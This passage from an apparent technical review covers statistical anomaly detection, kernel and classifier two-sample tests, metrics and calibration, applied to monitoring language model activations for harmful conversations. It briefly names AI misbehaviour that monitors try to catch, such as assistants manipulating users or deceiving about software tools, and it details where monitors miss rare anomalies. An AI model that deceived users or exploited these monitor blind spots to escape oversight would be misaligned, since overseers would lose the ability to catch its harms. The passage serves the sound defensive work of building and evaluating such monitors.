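| Supersymmetric particles | 8 | 18 seconds | 73 hours | Almost the same |
| Heavy Higgs bosons | 21 | 23 seconds | 112 hours | Higher |

Letizia and colleagues trained the kernel version on a server with two graphics cards and the networks on a cluster of ordinary processors. Despite the different hardware, the difference in training time matters in practice. They used 300 calibration replicas, which would take about two hours for the kernel version on the Higgs data but nearly four years for the network if run one after another.

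Both versions were less sensitive than a test designed for the specific signal, and they lost more sensitivity in higher dimensions. The signals ranged from 6 to 80 events among 20,000 in the muon data and from 1,000 to 2,500 among 100,000 in the Higgs data. Amram and colleagues say that the NPLM currently works best with relatively few features.

An activation with 4,096 numbers is far outside this range. If the coordinates are independent, distances between normal activations are nearly all the same, so a kernel with the recommended width has a value of about 0.6 for almost every pair. The kernel then barely distinguishes near pairs from far ones, and the fitted $f$ is close to linear. An operator would have to reduce the activations to far fewer dimensions before using this test to find a small local excess.

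### Maximum mean discrepancy

The best-known kernel alternative is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure that Gretton and colleagues introduced. It compares how similar points are within each set with how similar they are between the sets. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent points from the reference distribution $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ independent points from the inspected distribution $Q$. As *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives it,

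$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') .$$

We estimate the MMD by replacing each expectation with an average over pairs of points, excluding pairs of a point with itself. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest difference between the averages of a function $f$ on the two sets. The kernel determines which functions are available and limits their size. Like the NPLM, the MMD therefore finds a function that separates the sets, but it compares averages rather than likelihoods.

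With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A test based on it will therefore detect any fixed difference if the samples are large enough, a property that *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) calls universal consistency.

How large is large enough depends on the anomaly fraction $\varepsilon$. If the inspected batch comes from the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon A$, where $A$ is the distribution of the anomalies, then

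$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,A) .$$

When 1% of a batch is anomalous, the squared discrepancy is 10,000 times smaller than when the whole batch is. The extra $t$ from a small excess in the NPLM also shrinks with $\varepsilon^2$, so this weakness isn't specific to MMD.

MMD's particular weakness is that it does not adjust for how many points each region normally holds. With a simplified kernel that equals 1 for two points in the same bin and 0 otherwise, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets' bin proportions. An excess of 20 points therefore contributes the same amount whether the bin normally holds 10 points or 5,000, even though it is over 6 standard deviations in the small bin and about 0.3 in the large one. In a batch of 10,000, a chance change of one standard deviation in the large bin is about 50 points, which adds six times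 as much to $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ as the real excess of 20. The likelihood ratio does adjust for bin size, so the excess contributes about 26 to $t$ in the small bin and only 0.08 in the large one.

The kernel width matters too. A common rule sets it to the median distance between pairs of points. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites a finding that the power of the Gaussian-kernel test does not depend on the width once it exceeds this median. One likely reason is that for a very wide Gaussian kernel, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is approximately

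$$\frac{\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the means of the two distributions. Changing the width then only rescales the result. However, such a test compares little more than the means, and a small cluster containing 1% of the batch may hardly move the mean at all.

### Classifier two-sample tests

Another approach is to train any classifier to distinguish the inspected batch from the reference set, then measure its accuracy on points it has not seen. If the distributions are the same and the two sets are the same size, the classifier can only guess. For $m$ held-out points with labels $y_i$ and predictions $\hat y_i$, the test statistic is

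$$\hat a=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i],$$

which has mean $1/2$ and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt m)$ if there are no anomalies.

Even the best classifier's accuracy cannot exceed $1/2+\varepsilon/2$, because a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the inspected batch follows the reference distribution. With an anomaly fraction of 1%, the limit is 50.5%. Suppose both sets contain 10,000 points and we hold out half of each. Accuracy on the 10,000 held-out points has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so the best classifier would score only 1 standard deviation above chance. In the same situation, counting points in the right region gave a difference of about 10 standard deviations, or about 7 with half the batch. Accuracy does worse because nearly all the held-out points lie outside that region, where the classifier's labels are no better than chance, and the noise from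 those labels hides the excess.

A larger reference set describes normal data better but makes raw accuracy misleading, since a classifier that labels everything "reference" will usually be right. Grosso, Letizia and colleagues therefore adapted the accuracy test for sets of unequal size before comparing it with the NPLM. They also tried other measures of classification performance and applied standard one-dimensional tests to the classifier's output, as the statistician Jerome Friedman had suggested.

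The NPLM generally did better than these alternatives and had no critical failure on any benchmark. Fitting and testing on the same data, instead of setting some aside, improved its sensitivity, and so did using the likelihood ratio instead of a classification score. Grosso, Letizia and colleagues, some of whom developed the NPLM, acknowledge that such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Their benchmarks came mostly from physics but included both sharp features in sparse regions and departures in the bulk of the data.

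### Why one kernel width is not enough

A narrow kernel can fit a small, dense cluster of anomalies, and a wide one is better for an excess spread over a large region. In *Multiple testing for signal-agnostic searches of new physics with machine learning*, Grosso and Letizia (2024) measured how much the choice of width affects the kernel version of the NPLM. They ran the test with several widths on the same batch and combined the results.

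For the muon data, they used six widths. Five were percentiles of the distances between reference points, from the 1st to the 99th, and the sixth was about twice the 99th percentile. The table shows the power at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for three of these widths, for the single width chosen by the rule in Letizia and colleagues, and for three ways of combining all six. Three of the signals are new particles with different masses, given in GeV. The fourth is a new interaction that changes the distribution over a broad range.

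| Test | 180 GeV, very narrow | 300 GeV | 600 GeV | Broad interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1.19 | 9.6% | 10% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Width 4.23 | 3.7% | 13% | 6.6% | 13% |
| Width 8.0 | 2.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 22% |
| Width 3.0, from the rule | 3.1% | 13% | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Smallest p-value | 6.5% | 16% | 5.7% | 23% |
| Product of p-values | 8.9% | 18% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Average p-value | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

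Width 1.19 detects the very narrow signal about four times as often as width 8.0, but width 8.0 detects the broad signal about thirteen times as often as width 1.19. Of the four widths, the rule's width ties for best on the 300 GeV particle and is not the best for any other signal. Power is low in every case because the false-alarm rate is strict and the signals are weak.

Taking the smallest p-value works well when one kernel width is much better than the rest. Multiplying the p-values works well when several widths do well, and averaging them works well when all perform similarly. Grosso and Letizia recommend the smallest p-value as the most robust choice because it was often the best and never failed badly. They also tried a smooth version of the largest $t$, which performed poorly because it almost always selected the narrowest kernel, which produces a larger $t$ on any data.

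The smallest of six p-values is not itself a valid p-value. With six independent tests, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 in about 26% of anomaly-free batches. Grosso and Letizia therefore compare a batch's smallest p-value with the smallest p-values from anomaly-free batches. They choose widths that are far apart because tests with similar widths tend to give similar results. Adding more widths also takes more computing time.

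The combined test is sometimes more powerful than any of the individual tests. Another benchmark added 333 signal events to about 121,000 ordinary ones (0.3%). At a false-alarm rate of about 2%, tests with a single kernel width had a power of 18% to 29%, while all three combinations of p-values reached 36% or 37%. Grosso and Letizia varied only the width, so the combined test keeps any other bias of the kernel method, and Janssen's limit on total power still applies.

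SparKer, the test that Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues built for rare anomalies, also models $f$ with Gaussian kernels. It uses only a few of them, and training moves their centres.

### When the reference is slightly wrong

All of these tests are sensitive to any difference between the batch and the reference set, including differences caused by errors in the reference set. Suppose 1% of the reference set falls in a region that actually holds 1.05% of normal activations. A batch of a million would then show a false excess of 500 activations in that region, or 5 standard deviations. Amram and colleagues therefore recommend batch tests only when high-quality reference data are available. They warn that existing simulations of many kinds of collision are not accurate enough.

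One remedy is to let the reference vary in ways that the analyst already understands. A physicist may know that a detector could measure every momentum slightly too high, for example. The test then includes a nuisance parameter $\nu$ for the size of this error and becomes

$$t=2\log\frac{\max_{f,\nu}\mathcal{L}(f,\nu)}{\max_{\nu}\mathcal{L}(0,\nu)} .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(f,\nu)$ also includes constraints on $\nu$ from separate measurements. The denominator uses the value of $\nu$ that best fits the reference to the batch, so $t$ increases only if a distortion $f$ improves the fit beyond what adjusting $\nu$ can achieve. To learn how the reference changes with $\nu$, the analyst first trains networks on simulations with different values of $\nu$. An operator could try the same for a benign shift in activations, such as one from a growing share of conversations in Swahili, but would first have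 to anticipate the shift and collect examples of it.

### Testing predictions on held-out data

Researchers still disagree about how to obtain the p-value. By Wilks' theorem, under certain conditions, $t$ follows a chi-squared distribution when there are no anomalies. When $f$ is a neural network, NPLM's developers have limited its weights until the values of $t$ from the replicas match this distribution.

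*Neural-network-powered new-physics searches by predictive goodness of fit* (Lei, 2026) objects that neural networks violate the theorem's conditions. For example, when there is no anomaly to fit, the output weights should be zero, and the hidden layer's parameters then have no effect on the likelihood. Lei also objects that the limit on the weights affects both which signals the network can fit and whether the p-value is correct. In one five-dimensional benchmark, changing the second digit of this limit noticeably changed the distribution of $t$.

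Amram and colleagues agree that the evidence for the chi-squared distribution is only empirical. They say that in practice analysts estimate p-values from replicas and use the chi-squared fit mainly as a check and to tune the settings. Lei's objection is therefore strongest against p-values calculated directly from the chi-squared distribution. Replicas avoid that problem but take a lot of computation, and the analyst also has to check that they give the same distribution for different values of the nuisance parameters.

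Lei's alternative needs no replicas. It divides the batch into ten parts, fits $f$ on nine of them, and evaluates it on the tenth. If $f_k$ is the function fitted without part $D_k$, that part contributes

$$S_k=\sum_{x\in D_k} f_k(x)-\mathbb{E}_k\big[f_k\big],$$

where the second term is the sum we would expect if the part contained only normal points. The test repeats this for all ten parts, adds the contributions and divides the total by its estimated standard deviation. Without anomalies, the result should approximately follow a standard Gaussian, which gives a p-value directly. Chance patterns that $f_k$ learned from the other nine parts should not recur in $D_k$, so overfitting does not create a false excess.

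Holding out data normally reduces power, and Lei cites an earlier finding that splitting the data in half reduced the NPLM's power as much as discarding half the data. Rotating through ten parts recovers most of the lost power, because every point is used for both fitting and testing.

In simulations with an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was between 3% and 7% on a one-dimensional benchmark and between 3.5% and 5.8% on a five-dimensional benchmark with pairs of particles similar to the muon data. Changing the network's settings had little effect on these rates. Training the ten networks for one five-dimensional batch took about half a minute on a graphics card.

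Lei's test was less powerful than the NPLM at detecting a narrow peak in the five-dimensional data, with a median significance of 2.8 standard deviations compared with 3.9. It was more powerful at detecting a broad distortion, with 7.0 compared with 5.1. Lei attributes the weaker result to the small, briefly trained network, which has difficulty representing a narrow peak in a sparse region. The test could therefore miss rare anomalies in activations, which may also form small clusters.

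The theory behind the Gaussian result is also incomplete. It requires that replacing one training point changes the fitted $f$ by only a small fraction of its overall size. When there is no anomaly, $f$ is almost entirely noise, and this condition failed for every network Lei tried. Lei therefore adds a correction to the estimated standard deviation. On the five-dimensional benchmark, the false-alarm rate was about 5% with the correction and between 9% and 11% without it. The correction worked in the simulations, but Lei does not prove that it will work elsewhere.

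## How detectors are measured

AUROC summarises a detector's performance over every possible threshold. An operator uses only one threshold, usually one that very few normal cases exceed. A detector with a high AUROC can be useless at that threshold.

### Equal AUROC, different recall

AUROC is the average percentile of the anomalies' scores among the normal scores. An anomaly at the 90th percentile scores higher than 90% of normal cases. Very different sets of scores can have the same average, and therefore the same AUROC.

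Detector A scores 80% of anomalies above every normal case but cannot distinguish the other 20% from normal cases at all. Those 20% have an average percentile of 50 among the normal scores, so the AUROC is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. Detector B spreads all the anomalies evenly between the 81st and 99th percentiles of the normal scores, so their average percentile is 90 and its AUROC is also 0.9.

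| False-alarm rate | Recall of detector A | Recall of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0% |
| 5% | 81% | 22% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

Detector B is better for someone who can check a fifth of all normal cases, a false-alarm rate of 20%, but it detects no anomalies at a rate of 1%.

The ranking of real detectors also depends on the metric. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Ministral 8B, the one-class support vector machine had the highest unsupervised recall but an AUROC of only 0.829, lower than the Gaussian mixture, Mahalanobis distance and both of their own methods.

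### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A precision-recall curve shows how precision changes as we lower the threshold to catch more anomalies. In the earlier example of ten cases, the anomalies scored 24, 31, 40 and 55, and the two highest normal scores were 26 and 34. We can catch the anomalies at 55 and 40 without a false alarm, so precision is 100% up to a recall of 50%. To catch the one at 31, we must also flag the normal case at 34, which lowers precision to 75%. To catch the one at 24, we must also flag the normal case at 26, which lowers precision to 67%. The area under the curve is commonly estimated by averaging the precision at each of the four anomalies, which gives 0.85 here.

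With ten times as many normal cases and the same spread of scores, AUROC would still be 0.875, but the last two precisions would fall to 23% and 17%, and the average precision to 0.60. A detector that guesses at random has an expected precision equal to the share of anomalies in the test data, so an area of 0.3 under the precision-recall curve is no better than guessing if 30% of the cases are anomalies, but impressive if 0.1% are.

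The area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight than AUROC to the highest-scoring cases, and the two can rank detectors differently. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports both for a dataset of bank marketing records. The local outlier factor had a slightly higher AUROC than Deep SVDD (0.659 compared with 0.650) but a lower precision-recall area (0.205 compared with 0.247).

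The area under the precision-recall curve is useful for comparing detectors on the same data when anomalies are rare. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is more useful to an operator who can review only a limited number of alarms. It also stays about the same when anomalies are rarer, provided the cases themselves are similar, whereas precision falls. Chen and colleagues' data contains more unsafe examples than safe ones, so even a poor detector would have high precision on it.

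### When almost everything is harmless

Let $\pi$ be the share of conversations that are harmful, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-alarm rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector with 60% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 6 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,700 is correct.

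For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could raise only 6 false ones a day, a false-alarm rate of about 6 in a million. This assumes that recall stays at 60%, but raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lowers recall. If the scores of harmful and harmless conversations were both Gaussian with the same spread, recall would fall to about 4%. The detector would then catch one harmful conversation every three days and raise about 17 false alarms for each one it caught.

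The original detector could still select the 1% of conversations that receive a slower and more expensive automatic check, although people could not review every alarm. An alarm multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by $R/F$, or 60.

### How many normal cases a test needs

A low false-alarm rate takes many normal cases to establish. If the true rate is $F$, the probability of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent cases is $(1-F)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

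$$F \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A test with no false alarms in 3,000 normal cases shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%. One false alarm would raise that bound to about 0.16%.

Measuring the false-alarm rate takes more data than bounding it. A count of 100 false alarms has a random error of about 10, so its 95% interval extends about 20% either way. The table shows how many normal cases each task requires.

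| True or claimed false-alarm rate | Cases needed for a 95% bound, if none raises an alarm | Cases needed to measure the rate to within about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 6 in a million | 500,000 | 17 million |

These numbers assume independent cases. Three thousand prompts generated from ten templates provide much less evidence than three thousand prompts from different users.

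Feng and colleagues set their thresholds using 2,160 safe conversations, so a 1% false-alarm rate leaves about 22 above the threshold. The true rate at such a threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%, and their results change quickly in that range. Adding Mahalanobis distance to the guard model raised average recall from 33.7% to 34.9% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%. The comparison at 0.5% depends on the exact scores of the 11 highest-scoring safe conversations.

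### Measuring the power of a batch test

A batch test gives one result per batch, so measuring its power requires many batches. Grosso and colleagues mix known anomalies into normal data at a chosen fraction, run the test, and record whether it raises an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate. They repeat this 100 times, then do the same at other fractions to plot power against anomaly fraction.

Suppose all the anomalies fall in a known region that holds 1% of normal activations, and the test counts how many of a batch of 10,000 activations fall there. Its power is about 26% when 0.1% of the batch is anomalous, 64% at 0.2% and 91% at 0.3%. With no anomalies, the power curve should start at 5%. If it starts much higher, the test is raising too many false alarms. In a batch of 2,500, the power at 0.3% would be only about 44%, so a power curve is hard to interpret without the batch size.

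The number of repetitions limits how precisely the curve is known. In one experiment, Grosso and colleagues added pictures of striped textures to ordinary photographs, and SparKer had a power of 46% when the textures made up 1% of the batch. They report Clopper–Pearson intervals, which contain every value of the true power that would make the observed number of alarms reasonably likely. For 46 alarms in 100 batches, their 68% interval runs from about 41% to 51%, and a 95% interval would run from about 36% to 56%. Two tests may therefore be equally powerful even if there is a small gap between their 68% intervals.

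The threshold is estimated from a limited sample, so it has its own error. Grosso and colleagues set it with 300 calibration replicas. Only about 15 of these exceed a threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate, so the true rate could plausibly be 3% or 7%. If the threshold happened to be too low, the test would seem more powerful than it is.

For comparison, several point-scoring methods were also turned into batch tests by averaging their scores over each batch. This tests whether the average score can reveal a rare anomaly, but not whether the method can find a single extreme one. In a batch of 10,000, one activation scoring 20 standard deviations above the normal mean would be obvious by itself, but it would raise the batch average by only 0.2 standard deviations of that average.

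### How an evaluation can flatter a detector

An evaluation is too optimistic if the researcher uses the test anomalies to choose the detector's settings. Feng and colleagues avoided this when they combined the guard model with an anomaly score. They gave the anomaly score the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, without looking at the seven new kinds of misbehaviour.

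The paper compares six ways of computing the Mahalanobis distance, using activations from either the original model or the guard model and combining tokens in three ways. The version in the main results, which uses the guard model's last token, raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%. The other five raised it only to between 39.3% and 40.6%. This version appears to have been chosen based on the comparison, which used the same test sets as the main results. The paper gives a reason to expect it to work, which is that training the guard model concentrates safety information in the last token. Testing all six versions on a new set of failures would show how much of the advantage was luck.

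Grosso and colleagues use anomaly-free data to set a limit on how much each of SparKer's kernels can contribute. If a method's sensitivity depends on a single setting, such as the kernel width or the number of neighbours, they run it with several values of that setting and combine the results into one test, which they calibrate on anomaly-free batches. They also do this for the methods they compare with SparKer.

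A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. If a test's jailbreaks wrap each request in a long story and its harmless prompts are short questions, a detector that measures only length will have a high AUROC. A simple check is to use length as the anomaly score and calculate its AUROC. Feng and colleagues compared their test sets with the training data by length and reading level and found substantial overlap, so these properties alone would not easily identify the misbehaviour.

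Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation for a detector's performance. The mathematics problems in Chen and colleagues' safe data are easy to tell apart from hate speech by subject alone, although the harmless parts of the test benchmarks are harder to distinguish this way. A stricter test would pair every harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar length on the same topic.

If all the normal test cases come from the same sources as the reference set, the evaluation will also underestimate false alarms. Nearly all of Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations set off a false alarm. At that rate, if 1% of a service's harmless conversations were in Swahili, its overall false-alarm rate would roughly double from 1% to 2%. In the example of a million conversations a day, this would add nearly 10,000 false alarms.

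Average recall can combine anomalies that a detector nearly always catches with others that it nearly always misses, so adding another easy category would raise the average without improving the detector. Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 44.8%, which includes 91.3% on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation. The seven new kinds alone average 38.1%, compared with 31.3% for the guard model without the anomaly score. Among those seven, recall is 87.8% on conversations in which the assistant tries to control the user, but less than 10% on insecure code and both kinds of deception about software tools.

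### Does any method win overall?

The broadest comparisons of anomaly detectors use tabular data, in which each case is a row of numbers. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 algorithms, including 14 unsupervised ones with default settings, on 57 datasets. It ranked the algorithms on each dataset and tested whether any was consistently better than another. No unsupervised method was statistically better than all the rest.

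Controlling the kind of anomaly changed the result. Models fitted to the normal part of real datasets generated four kinds of artificial anomaly.

| Kind of anomaly | How it differs from normal data | Best unsupervised method |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Same clusters, but with five times the variance | Local outlier factor |
| Global | Spread evenly over slightly more than the whole normal range | Nearest neighbours |
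| Dependency | Each feature is normal, but the usual correlations are missing | Nearest neighbours |
| Clustered | Groups centred far from the normal data | One-class support vector machine |

The local outlier factor was the best method for local anomalies but did poorly on clustered ones. On local, global and dependency anomalies, the best unsupervised method beat most methods that had labels. Han and colleagues suggest that a few labelled examples cannot represent all the ways a local anomaly may be unusual, whereas clustered anomalies resemble each other, so a few labels help a lot. On the original datasets, which mix several kinds of anomaly, most semi-supervised methods needed labels for only 1% of the anomalies to beat the best unsupervised method.

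The benchmark's training data contain some anomalies, and the unsupervised methods also depended on these being rare. When Han and colleagues repeated each anomaly six times, the median AUROC of these methods fell by about 16%. Anomalies in a reference set of activations could reduce detection performance similarly.

Newer comparisons have not produced a clear winner. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) tested 17 methods on 47 of the ADBench datasets. Its proposed method had the best average rank, but that rank was 5.6, and it came first on only about 7 datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.762 for the isolation forest. *FlexTab* (2026) also found essentially no statistical difference between unsupervised methods on ADBench and describes nearest neighbours as no less reasonable a choice than more complicated methods.

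Methods may differ in quality even when a test finds no difference between them. Fourteen methods make 91 pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons makes a small but real advantage hard to confirm, even with 57 datasets. More data may help. *TaskBridge* (2026) uses the 790 datasets in ODDBench, a newer collection, and reports each method's average performance and how often it is among the best three. The choice of summary still matters, since one detector, FoMo-0D, ranks from 2nd to 14th across its eight reported figures.

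Even with a few labels, no method is best on every dataset. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares 17 methods that use limited or imperfect labels. One of them, GANomaly, came first on a fraud dataset and last on two others.

These rankings offer only limited guidance for language models. Ten of the ADBench datasets use vectors from neural networks, including vectors that the language model BERT computes from texts. But their anomalies come from categories other than the one treated as normal, so they test whether a detector detects a change of category rather than harm.

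## Keeping false alarms at a stated rate

An anomaly score has no fixed scale, so an operator who wants to flag only 1% of normal cases has to find the score that 1% of normal cases exceed. The operator can estimate this threshold by scoring normal cases that were not used to fit the detector. A batch test needs the same calibration, but each score comes from a whole batch, so it requires far more normal cases.

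### Thresholds from held-out scores

Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the anomaly scores of $n$ held-out normal cases. The conformal p-value of a new case with score $s$ is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i : s_i\ge s\}}{n+1},$$

where # counts the held-out scores at least as high as the new one. In the earlier example of ten cases, the six normal scores were 12, 15, 18, 21, 26 and 34. If these are the held-out scores, a new activation that scores 31 has a p-value of 2/7, or 0.29. One that scores 55 has a p-value of 1/7, the lowest that six held-out scores can give. Flagging cases at $p\le 0.05$ takes at least 19 held-out scores. With 999 of them, flagging at $p\le 0.01$ means raising an alarm whenever a score exceeds the tenth highest.

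The formula works because a new normal case is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. This requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the held-out and new cases would not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The false-alarm rate is correct for any distribution of scores, even if the detector is bad and has poor recall. However, the detector must not be fitted to the held-out cases, because detectors tend to give lower scores to the data they were fitted on.

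Bates, Candès and colleagues point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that the guarantee holds only on average over possible held-out sets. An operator has only one held-out set, so its random error carries over to the false-alarm rate, as it did for Feng and colleagues' threshold.

Bates and colleagues also offer a method with a stronger guarantee. It raises each p-value enough to make the whole set valid for a chosen share of operators, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out cases, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The detector therefore misses some anomalies it would otherwise have caught.

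### Testing many activations together

If an operator tests 10,000 normal conversations at a 1% false alarm rate, about 100 will set off an alarm. One response is the Bonferroni correction, which makes even a single false alarm unlikely by dividing the permitted overall rate by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and a 5% overall limit, an alarm requires a p-value below 0.000005. This threshold is so strict that it misses most real anomalies.

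The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{N}\,\alpha ,$$

and flags the $k$ cases with the smallest p-values. Suppose five cases have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.3 and 0.7, and $\alpha$ is 5%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three cases. Bonferroni would flag only the first. The procedure works because about $N \times k\alpha/N = k\alpha$ normal cases should fall below the limit by chance, which is a share $\alpha$ of the $k$ alarms.

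Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, compared the Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections on a simulated search through 50 categories of collision, 10 of which contained a signal. With no correction, about one in five flagged categories contained no signal. With Bonferroni, searches found 3.4 of the 10 signals on average, and 4% of them flagged at least one category that had no signal. With Benjamini–Hochberg, they found 4.9 signals on average with a false discovery rate of 4.1%, but 22% of them flagged at least one category that had no signal. The paper recommends Benjamini–Hochberg for screening, where a false lead results only in a follow-up study.

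Conformal p-values computed from the same held-out set are not independent, because if the held-out cases happen to have low scores, every new case looks more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate if the normal cases are independent of each other. This guarantee, too, holds on average over held-out sets.

Controlling the false discovery rate can also require a large held-out set. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations are anomalies that outscore every normal conversation, and we accept a false discovery rate of 10%. We would need about 9,000 held-out conversations. With only 1,000, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. About ten normal conversations would get the same p-value as the anomalies, so the procedure would flag nothing.

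Other ways of combining conformal p-values, such as Fisher's method, exceed the stated false-alarm rate. Fisher's method tests a batch of $m$ inputs by comparing $-2\sum\log p_i$ with a chi-squared distribution. Any two of the p-values have a correlation of about $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of the held-out set, and these small correlations add up in a large batch. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times as large as the held-out set, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5% on average, and a rate above 71% for one held-out set in ten. If the held-out set is ten times as large as the batch, the average rate is 5.8%. Their correction divides the statistic's deviation from its expected value of $2m$ by $\sqrt{1+m/n}$.

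### Calibrating a batch test with replicas

The NPLM and SparKer get their p-values from calibration replicas. If $k$ of $N$ replicas give a test statistic at least as large as the inspected batch does, Grosso and Letizia calculate the p-value as

$$\hat p=\frac{k+1}{N+1}.$$

This is the conformal formula applied to batches instead of single cases, so it also has a minimum p-value. With 300 replicas, that minimum is 1/301 (about 0.0033, equivalent to about 2.7 standard deviations), however extreme the batch is.

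Physicists conventionally require 5 standard deviations to claim a discovery, which corresponds to a p-value of $2.87\times10^{-7}$. Measuring a p-value that small takes at least 3.5 million replicas, and Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons estimate that about ten million are needed in practice. The kernel version of the NPLM took 23 seconds to train on the Higgs data, so ten million fits would take over seven years on one machine.

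The standard goes back to a 1968 survey by Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 possible bumps in graphs every year. With 100,000 bumps a year and a threshold of 5 standard deviations, chance would produce a false particle about once every 35 years. An operator can usually accept false alarms more often than that. Someone who tests a batch every hour and will accept one false alarm a year needs a p-value threshold of about 0.0001, or 3.7 standard deviations. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 8,759 replicas, or about 56 hours of computing at the same speed.

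Physicists can often simulate more collisions to make replicas, but an operator has a limited supply of normal activations, and 300 separate replicas of 10,000 activations each would use three million. Grosso and colleagues calibrate SparKer on resampled anomaly-free data. But if an operator resamples from the reference set itself, the replicas will match it more closely than a new batch would. With a reference set five times the size of the batch, the differences between a new normal batch and the reference have 20% more variance than those between a replica and the reference.

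A permutation test avoids this problem. It pools the batch with the reference set, then repeatedly picks a random group of activations to act as the batch and reruns the test, which requires a new fit each time. If both come from the same distribution, every way of dividing the pool is equally likely, so the p-value is exact. Amram and colleagues explain that shuffling spreads any anomalies across both groups, which makes the original division stand out.

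### The chi-squared shortcut

For large samples, Wilks' theorem can make replicas unnecessary. It predicts that $t$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter in the alternative. In the earlier example, a single bin had 130 points where we expected 100, and $t$ was 8.2 with one free parameter. Chance produces a value at least that large 0.4% of the time.

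Lei's objection to using the theorem with neural networks also applies to a kernel with an adjustable centre, because the centre is undefined when the kernel's height is zero. In a normal batch, fitting moves the centre to the largest chance excess, which makes $t$ larger than the theorem predicts.

For simple searches, physicists have another shortcut, which Gross and Vitells based on work by the statistician Davies. They slide a template of fixed shape along one variable, such as mass, and compute $t$ at each position. Every rise of this curve above a high level $c$ is a separate opportunity for a false discovery. These rises are too rare to count directly, but about 100 replicas are enough to count the rises above a low level $c_0$. For a template with one adjustable height, the number then falls in a known way:

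$$\langle N(c)\rangle=\langle N(c_0)\rangle\, e^{-(c-c_0)/2}.$$

In an example by Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, the highest peak in a dataset without a signal had $t = 4.5$. The probability of a peak at least that high at a position chosen in advance is about 1.7%. The curve rose above 0.5 an average of 4.6 times, so the expected number of rises above 4.5 is $4.6\,e^{-2}$, or 0.62. Adding the 1.7% gives about 0.65, so chance alone would usually produce a peak this high somewhere in the range.

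This extrapolation assumes that the statistic has a chi-squared form at each position. A learned detector's statistic generally doesn't, so there is no known formula for its far tail, and the operator still has to run replicas.

### Looking everywhere at once

In the last example, 1.7% is the local p-value, which applies to one position, and 65% is the global p-value, which applies to the whole search. The difference between them is the look-elsewhere effect.

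People are bad at allowing for this by eye. The physicist Luis Alvarez described a program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones with no signal. The first experimenter to use it picked two simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

A learned detector searches without an explicit list of places, because training adjusts it to whatever excesses the batch contains. In *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025) first tested a simple case. They drew 25,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, divided the plane into 25 bins, chose the bin with the largest relative excess and calculated its p-value. When they chose and tested the bin on the same points, the p-values were much too small. In the same situation, neural networks and boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, also produced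 p-values that were much too small.

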